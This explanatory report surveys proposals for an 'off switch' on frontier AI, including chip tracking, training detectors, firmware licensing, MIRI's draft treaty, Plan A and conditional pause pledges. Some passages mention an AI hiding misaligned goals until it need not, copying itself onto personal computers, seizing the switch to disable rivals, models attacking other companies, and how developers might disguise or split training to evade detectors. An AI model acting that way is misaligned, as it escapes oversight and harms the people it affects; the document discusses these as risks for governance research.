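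Inspectors can count the chips at sites they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now and cites the precedent of nuclear inspectors, who also rely on cameras and satellites. But inspections take a lot of labour and do not show what the chips do between visits.

### Checking and limiting what chips do

Data centres can use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones. A halt that allowed people to keep using today's products would need a way to tell these two uses apart. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes several methods from papers that MIRI's researchers presented in July 2026.

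One method is a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. A developer could try to disguise the training, so the researchers also described how to build detectors for disguised work. A second method is to repeat a sample of the owner's declared calculations. MIRI's Naci Cankaya showed that auditors can reproduce a model's answers exactly, even on different hardware, if they know how the owner set up the original machines. If the answers match exactly, the owner cannot have hidden other information in small differences. A third team designed a device that would record encrypted fingerprints of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Auditors could later ask the owner for the original data and check that it matches the fingerprints.

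Barnett warns that such methods have to survive attacks by governments, which is much harder than working in a demonstration. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the owner turn off the chips and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort, but it would stop all the useful work those chips were doing.

Governments could also build limits into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to build a "Compute Pause Button". Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, is a co-author.

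Al Ramiah and colleagues think the quickest option is *offline licensing*, which could be ready within a year if it used firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Each chip would be allowed a set number of operations, then stop or slow down. To restore it, the owner would need a new licence from a regulator, who could refuse. The chip would not need an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. But a skilled attacker might alter the firmware or forge a licence.

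A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. These processors would count the operations used to train a model and stop the training at the limit. A developer might still evade the limit by splitting a large run into many that looked separate. This hardware would take several years to develop.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider restricting how many chips can work together, but researchers at Google DeepMind have already trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity. Another option, *model locking*, would encrypt a model so that it could run only on approved hardware. This would make stolen copies less useful but would not stop the original developer from misusing the model.

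If a company commits a violation, a government could fine it, seize its chips or refuse it a licence. Barnett considers diplomatic and economic pressure against another state and, in an extreme case, military force, which Yudkowsky also proposed in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after a violation is discovered. This is a serious gap, because inspections are unlikely to deter a state that expects no consequences.

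Some parts of the switch are much closer to being ready than others:

| Task | In use or ready to use | Prototypes | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chip production | Export controls on chipmaking machines | | Inspections of chip factories under a treaty |
| Locate chips | Sales records and site visits | Location checks by signal delay | Tamper-proof location checks on every new chip |
| Find hidden sites | Satellite searches for large sites | | Reliable searches for small ones |
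| Check what chips do | Inspectors on site, or turning the chips off | Training detectors and exact repetition of calculations | Recording devices on data cables |
| Limit what chips do | Laws that add duties above a compute threshold | | Offline licences, sealed supervisors and model locking |
| Respond to violations | National courts and regulators | | Agreed international penalties |

Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures in 2025. They found no technological obstacle to 15 of them, while 8 lacked a working prototype. The 15 without a technological obstacle are not necessarily acceptable, since they include espionage and tracking leading researchers.

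### A training limit in numbers

Proposed limits on the computation used in a single training run differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^25 in the PauseAI-linked paper and 10^27 in two other plans.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the combined speed of 16 H100 chips as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that they reach 40% of that speed in practice. One H100 then performs 396 trillion operations per second, or about 3.4 × 10^19 per day, and would need about 292,000 days to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips would need 29 days, and 1,000 chips would need almost ten months.

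Satellites could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but might miss one with 1,000, so a patient violator could already exceed this limit at a site that is hard to detect.

Better training methods make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how this would affect a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today, if the developer trains it for 29 days.

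| Years from now | Operations needed, 3-fold yearly gain | H100s needed | Operations needed, 60-fold yearly gain | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 170 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^19 | Fewer than 1 |

To keep preventing the same model, a government would have to lower its limit to the figures in the table. With the slower gain, 14 chips would be enough after six years, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let people own unregistered. With the faster gain, the number needed would fall below 16 in less than two years. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, so a violator could need even fewer.

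This would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, because 10^25 is only about GPT-4's level. A dangerous model may take far more compute at first, and nobody knows how much, but the amount needed would fall at the same rate.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limit. The experts would lower it if new models matched older ones on a broad set of tests while using less compute. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules, including many with no interest in building superintelligence.

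### Better methods, scattered sites and released models

Governments could try to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need such restrictions. Restricting research goes much further than controlling chips, because a new training method is an idea that researchers can share in conversation.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes how governments could check that others were following the rules. Inspectors could review developers' training data or automatically scan what people ask AI models for signs of forbidden research. People with small secret data centres would probably also want to use the large monitored ones, which would give inspectors a chance to catch them. Scher prefers automated reviews that involve a person only when necessary, and thinks whistleblower protection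 would be easy to introduce.

The number of people who can advance frontier AI is still fairly small, so a government that secretly recruited many of them would risk discovery. Barnett expects this risk to disappear if AI systems can do the research themselves. A state would then need chips and a capable model instead of many researchers, so outsiders could not detect its project by noticing that leading scientists had stopped publishing.

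A developer could also spread one training run over many sites. Each site would work on part of the data and regularly exchange results with the others over the internet. MIRI's Robi Rahman simulated this and found that a network of clusters, each too small to require monitoring, could pass 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware. A large company or a government could afford that.

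To make such a network harder to hide, MIRI now proposes that the registration requirement for a cluster depend on its memory as well as its speed. A secret network would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of clusters, and any technician might report the network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep the network secret.

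That reply depends on finding most of the chips first. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s working efficiently in one place would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate allows for about a million untraced chips, though they may be spread among many owners. An informer might also find it harder to reach foreign inspectors from a dictatorship than from a democracy.

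Control of chips is weakest once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few can run the finished model. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company published a dangerous model, governments could not be sure of finding every copy. Even a company that kept its model private could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

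Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models but let people keep using existing ones, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model did spread, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well. An AI system that copied itself onto personal computers would be even harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electricity grid or destroying electronics with electromagnetic weapons, but are unsure whether even these measures would work.

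### Who would control the switch

MIRI does not deny that an off switch could help a dictator. Barnett and Scher give their own plan a medium risk of lock-in, and Barnett and colleagues call their measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". A government that can refuse licences to a dangerous project can also refuse them to a newspaper or an opposition party. Nora Belrose fears that enforcing a pause could lead to a global tyranny. Her concern applies here even if governments never order a halt, because the monitoring would already be in place.

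Their main reply is that waiting would require more surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If dangerous training came to need only a few chips, inspectors might have to monitor gaming computers. People who expect governments to intervene eventually therefore have reason to prefer the smaller monitoring system now, though those who doubt the danger would, in their view, be giving up some privacy for nothing.

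Some of the cheaper measures would also concentrate power. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing time instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres that are easy to monitor. It would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on the companies that own those data centres, some of which build frontier AI themselves.

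Barnett and Scher would reduce the risk of abuse by putting the off switch under joint international control, with the same rules for every country. They think this is much safer than leaving it with one government that had won the race to superintelligence. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI.

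Joint control also requires a rule for when the parties disagree. If the United States and China both had to approve every new chip licence, either could stop the other's AI by refusing, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. If instead the chips kept working until both countries agreed to stop them, neither could shut down the other's AI alone, but either could block a halt. Halt advocates would prefer the first arrangement and opponents the second.

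Hackers might also try to seize the switch, or an AI system might use it to turn off its competitors. Barnett and Scher list both dangers as subjects for research. They have not settled which institution should control the switch or whether an American president already has the legal power to halt AI development.

### A switch that nobody uses

PauseAI would halt AI development as soon as the means existed. For people who think the danger is already too great, the ability to halt AI may be worth very little without a promise to use it. Politicians could pass a law on chip tracking and say they had dealt with the problem. Companies could argue that it was now safe to continue because somebody could stop them later.

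The argument for building the switch early also supports using it early, since nobody knows when it will be too late. Barnett expects a halt to become politically harder as people come to depend on AI, investors count on further progress and the companies gain influence. If governments take a few years to build the switch, voters might no longer want them to use it.

MIRI's researchers would prefer to halt AI development, but because they cannot get a halt, they ask for the means to impose one. Governments would need the same chip records and inspections to enforce an agreed halt, so building them early need not delay one. It could also make an agreement easier to reach. Many people reject a halt because they expect China to cheat, and a working inspection system would weaken that objection.

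Barnett and Scher leave the question of when to use the switch to future research, so the proposal still has no trigger. Halt advocates could ask lawmakers to name one in the law that funds the switch, so that the companies could not delay a decision forever. The advocates would then have to agree on a trigger with people who support chip tracking only to stop smuggling and who may never want a halt.

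## Draft treaties that slow or halt AI in stages

MIRI has drafted an agreement that would use its off switch, a revised version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a rival course, which it calls Plan A. Both proposals start with a deal between the United States and China and would at first stop the training of more capable models. MIRI's agreement would then keep development halted, perhaps for decades, while Plan A would let it resume after a long negotiation, slowly and under joint supervision.

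### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states under an Executive Council. The United States and China would be its first members, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its head could change the agreement's limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

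Unlike the Sanders bill, the agreement does not require a difficult judgment about whether a new model counts as superintelligence, because it limits the amount of computation used in training. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
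| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, when training an existing model further | Ban |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit for new models to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

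Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify. Those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computers.

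The size of cluster that can go unregistered is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently in a fast, low-precision mode would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, ten weeks to perform 10^23 and two years to perform 10^24. The limit for training an existing model further is 10^23, so someone with half a million dollars could buy these chips and exceed that limit without having to register them.

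Better training methods would weaken these limits, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

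American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects came close to those the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so keeping track of many of them may be feasible. But they accept that a few people looking for an entirely new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers.

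A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. This is a serious weakness, because cheating by those two countries would matter most. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to people who exposed violations.

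Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and could not annex territory. A member that cheated could face the same measures.

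Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. These were attacks by stronger states on a weaker one, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the violator were China or the United States.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting its restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build it. These conditions are not binding, and the Council would decide when to lift the restrictions. Because its decisions must be unanimous, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place alone.

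A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. The United States would lose the most by leaving, because most AI chips are in American data centres. Scher and colleagues admit it is hard to stop a determined state from withdrawing. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

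### Plan A's route to 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project were already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a story, but it recommends a course of action. In it, American leaders make good decisions, other governments behave as they plausibly would in real life, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

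*A short summary of AI 2040* describes the first stages. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, covers the later ones in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Period | What governments do | What developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Declare their chips, stop new training runs and negotiate | Run existing models |
| After the negotiations | Allow training again in monitored data centres | Train new models if they publish their methods |
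| Early 2030s | Raise a shared limit on capabilities, at the same time and rate in both countries | Build models up to the limit |
| Mid-2030s | Pause at the level of the best human experts | Use such models widely, including for alignment research |
| About 2040 | Hand some powers to AI once they are very certain that it is aligned | Begin building superintelligence |

The publication rule, which the plan calls *total research transparency*, would let outsiders look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, so no single company or government would control the best AI. Developers would still keep the weights of their frontier models private, because someone could use them to speed up a secret project's research.

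During the long pause in the 2030s, safety would depend mainly on confinement. The AI systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause would come before one is built. If researchers had not solved alignment by 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

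Kokotajlo worries about the overhang if the deal collapsed, because the world would by then have perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips. Plan A would therefore have each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them, and both would be back roughly where they started. The plan calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

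80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives the authors' estimate that something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo still recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks that in a race like the present one, people would more likely than not lose control of AI.

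The scenario also sketches four other plans, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan S would shut down frontier development. Under Plan B, the United States would try to sabotage rival projects to gain time, and under Plan C, it would use up its lead over China to work on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence.

### Pausing before there is a deal

By December 2026, the group wanted the United States to stop before China agreed to anything. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replied to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely.

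Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the United States probably needs an agreement. It should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, for which he links to MIRI's draft. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. It would then follow Plan B, going as slowly as it could without losing to China and trying to slow China down too.

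If the United States paused AI development while negotiating a treaty, it could lose its lead before the talks ended. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, whereas the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Kokotajlo expects a pause to last somewhat longer than this comparison suggests, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down too. But the United States would still lose more of its lead as the talks went on.

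That lead is also one of China's main reasons to make a deal. Alexander argues that China might accept a slowdown because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. An early pause would give China some of that benefit without any concession in return. Lifland is betting that the pause would do more to convince China that the US is sincere than to weaken the American position.

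His fallback is an if-then commitment with a vague trigger. Chinese negotiators could keep talking for a year while their companies caught up, and American officials would disagree about whether China was stalling. Halt advocates would fear that Washington would declare failure too soon, while opponents would fear that it would wait too long.

### A long halt or a controlled build-up

Supporters of the two plans agree on most of the early steps, including an inventory of the world's chips. Both camps also expect people to build superintelligence eventually. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The two camps disagree mainly about what to do once governments have the race under control.

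Part of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it, but could plausibly finish in a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that most people would push on regardless. He still would not consider an attempt at Plan A hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S.

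The AI systems doing alignment research would also have to be trustworthy before they had solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. Scher and colleagues argue that the first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo recognises that an intelligent system with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer needed to. Plan A proposes getting useful work from systems that people do not fully trust, while guards and other AI systems watch them. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that it may be very difficult to make AI competent enough at philosophy to take over the remaining problems.

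A long halt could still allow such research, because the technical body in MIRI's draft treaty could approve a large training run if safety researchers showed they needed it. Supporters of a controlled build-up reply that once the body starts approving new models, the world is more or less following Plan A. They also think MIRI's restrictions would slow alignment research in the meantime, much as Belrose argued about the 2023 pause. How much the plans differ in practice would depend on how often the body approved new models.

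The other large disagreement is about how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project expects any treaty to fail eventually, as the START treaties did after about thirty years, and its members have seen similar agreements often break down in war games. Secret projects are another reason to hurry. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the chips they missed. The group would therefore use the safest years of the agreement to make progress on alignment.

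MIRI can point to a longer-lived example in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, on which it modelled parts of its draft. That treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, but it has not stopped a few more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody can risk even one failure with superintelligence. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between living with a possible secret project and ending the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

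The risk of collapse is also an argument against Plan A, because Plan A would keep adding chips. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder". According to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a shortage of chips might otherwise have prevented a sudden burst of AI-driven progress. If the deal failed after years of construction, that shortage would be gone. Plan A depends on both countries destroying their new data centres when they trust each other least.

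One participant in the forum discussion suggested a compromise that would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly but let research on methods continue, slowed by the lack of computing power. The participant thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would leave less to destroy if the deal failed, but researchers would have fewer chips for safety experiments.

The plans differ most sharply on publication. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, while publishing the same information could be an offence under MIRI's draft. One critic of Plan A wanted to stop researchers from sharing advances, fearing that somebody would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant raised the possibility that only the American and Chinese governments would know of such a method, in which case each could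 use it without the other being able to tell. Kokotajlo also objected that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

### Why opponents of a halt reject both

People who do not expect superintelligence soon have no reason to accept either plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he did not know where to begin. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like him, do not. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, agrees that anyone with Lee's expectations should oppose Plan A and say so.

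Alexander tries to win over people who want faster progress by promising them more of it. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs while the government pays everyone a dividend. He argues that someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050 could have it by 2035. This may appeal to enthusiasts who already believe AI can do such things. Sceptics will find the growth figures as hard to believe as the danger, and workers may not see the loss of nearly all jobs as a concession. MIRI's draft makes no comparable promise. It would preserve access to existing AI, but MIRI lists the loss of future benefits among its drawbacks.

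Plan A also gives opponents more reason to fear authoritarian rule, because its controls would cover much of the economy once AI did most of the work. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. A critic could accept this argument for some public control and still prefer ordinary regulation in each country to a council run by Washington and Beijing.

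American opponents also doubt that China would keep its word. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would succeed in its scenario below 10%, too low to make cheating worthwhile. A reader replied that slowing the United States might be a goal in itself, so China could gain from signing even if its secret project failed. The plans' terms could arouse similar suspicion. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would give up its lead. Kyle Corbitt, another critic of Plan A, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the United States had chosen Canada because it was a soft target.

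Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading companies, which would lose the chance to dominate the industry. Individual employees may take a different view. Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with everything in the plan, but loved its emphasis on transparency and on sharing AI widely.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign their agreement now, and they offer a possible route to it in six stages. In the first, the two countries' leaders would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and begin to track chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and share more information. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test inspections, and in the fourth,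 they would put the full agreement into force. The last two stages would be preparing for superintelligence and then building it.

The United States and China took a first step in 2024, when they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. News of a hotline between them for AI incidents followed in September 2026. MIRI lists a hotline among the things governments could do immediately. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's models had attacked other companies that July, American officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident.

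A hotline does not limit what either country builds or give inspectors access to data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers until 1972. News of the AI hotline came in the same month that Trump rejected international control at the United Nations.

The next steps on MIRI's route would require much more trust. Each country would warn the other before its largest training runs. Once a year, each would also confidentially disclose what its most important AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are.

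## Promises to stop if everyone else stops

The head of an AI company can promise today to stop if competitors do, without waiting for governments to want a treaty. Several have said something close to this. The promise takes effect when competitors stop, so nobody has to test a model or agree on how dangerous it is. But each company has to know what the others are doing and believe that they will keep their word.

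### When a conditional promise works

People who doubt that companies or countries could agree to stop often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon do in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although each would rather both stopped than both continued. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race may instead be an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will.

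The essay's model shows how the same race can be either. In it, two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. If the winner keeps control of it, the winner gains as much as the other company loses. If the winner loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. If both companies stop, nothing changes.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each company 40. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, a company can expect these results:

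| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 0 | −13 |
| **Company continues** | 5 | −4 |

If both companies continue, the possible win and the possible loss cancel out, which leaves a 10% chance of losing 40 points, or an expected result of −4. A company that continues alone also has a 90% chance of winning 10 points, so it can expect 9 − 4 = 5. A company that stops alone has a 90% chance of losing 10 points instead, so it can expect −9 − 4 = −13.

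This is a prisoner's dilemma, because continuing is better for the company whether or not the rival stops. A promise to stop if the rival stops would not be believable, since the company could gain 5 points by breaking it once the rival had stopped. The promise needs enforcement, and a penalty of more than 5 points for continuing would be enough.

Now suppose the winner has a 30% chance of losing control:

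| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 0 | −19 |
| **Company continues** | −5 | −12 |

This is an assurance game. A company whose rival has stopped would now lose 5 points by continuing, so it has no reason to break its promise. But stopping alone is still the worst result, so a company that had to choose without knowing its rival's decision should stop only if it thought the rival was at least 58% likely to stop too. A mutual stop is harder to achieve with more competitors. If six rivals were each 90% likely to stop, and decided independently, the chance that all six would stop would be only 53%.

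With these payoffs, the race becomes an assurance game when the chance of losing control passes 20%. In general, the chance has to exceed W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, have both put the risk at 10% or more, so an agreement should be possible by the companies' own estimates.

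One commenter replied that winning might be worth far more than this assumes, since the winner could shape the whole future and might expect superintelligence to cure ageing. If winning were as good as a catastrophe is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%. Rivals may also disagree about the risk. With the original payoffs, a company that estimated it at 30% would keep a conditional promise, but one that estimated it at 10% would break it.

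States could face an assurance game too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the AI race between states a "trust dilemma". They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue from those assumptions that a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control, so cooperation is the better strategy.

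Being able to check on a rival helps, but it can also encourage companies to wait. In a game-theory paper that Clark (2026) summarised in *Import AI 468*, a company that stops first is betting that its rival is willing to follow and will hear the news soon. Faster news makes this bet more attractive, but it also reduces what each company loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

### The hunger strikes and Hassabis's condition

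Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He objected that only the signatories would have stopped, and that a useful pause would require the whole world, including China, to take part and someone to monitor it. He also worried that computing power would build up during a pause, creating an "overhang". After a ten-year moratorium, he said, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre.

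In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike with different demands. Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and demanded an immediate halt to frontier development. Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race marches, sat outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters and asked for a conditional promise. Both men were living on water, electrolytes and vitamins as they entered their second week, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*.

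Trazzi described his demand in two ways. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop *developing* frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. In a Business Insider essay (2025), he asked for a promise not to *release* another frontier model. A company that kept only the second promise could still train models and use them internally, and OpenAI's 2026 break-in began with models in internal testing.

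Anthropic could not have met Reichstadter's demand without falling behind its competitors. Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to promise to stop if its competitors agreed to stop too, so it would have given up nothing until they agreed. One critic thought the competitors would almost certainly not agree unless the American government told them to, and that Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to lobby the government to do so.

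In 2026 Hassabis said he would back a pause that every company and every country joined. Trazzi had wanted something similar, but Hassabis's condition was much stricter, since one small country could prevent the pause by refusing. The condition deals with his complaint that only some developers would have stopped in 2023, but not with the overhang.

Hassabis has since proposed something easier to set up, a standards body for frontier AI within the American government. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* compares it to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. In August 2026 he moved from chief executive to chairman, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. A new chief executive might not feel bound by what Hassabis said in an interview or on stage.

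### Researchers who would stop together

A company's researchers might want to stop even if its leaders do not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have each researcher promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open. It names seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. To keep the promise, researchers could take unpaid leave, or come to work but do only safety research.

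The organisers would first ask researchers whether they would sign any version. They would then collect signatures on a secure website that checked where each person worked. The website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the company, and would keep signatories' names secret until every company reached N. This is a sensible answer to the main difficulty of an assurance game, because nobody would have to stop, or reveal that they were willing to, before enough colleagues had agreed to join them.

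The pledge was modeled on a decision by biologists to halt their work on *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, because they could not rule out that success would lead to catastrophe. But AI researchers would have more to lose. They might be fired, and a foreigner who lost a job in the United States could have only 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor an H-1B visa. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. The proposal also has no way to confirm where people work without the risk that their employers find out.

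Every company must reach N signatures, so a shortage at DeepSeek alone would prevent the walkout. A low N would make this less likely but also shrink the walkout. If N were 100, the seven companies would lose 700 people. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have 5,000 technical researchers, so roughly six out of seven could still be at work. A commenter on the proposal said that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author thought the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that this might not last.

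The author sees some value in the pledge even if it never takes effect. A large number of signatures would show that researchers were willing to risk their careers, which is stronger evidence of concern than an ordinary open letter. (The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) did not ask anyone to stop work.) If hardly anyone signed, governments would have less reason to leave safety to the industry.

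### Whether one company should go first

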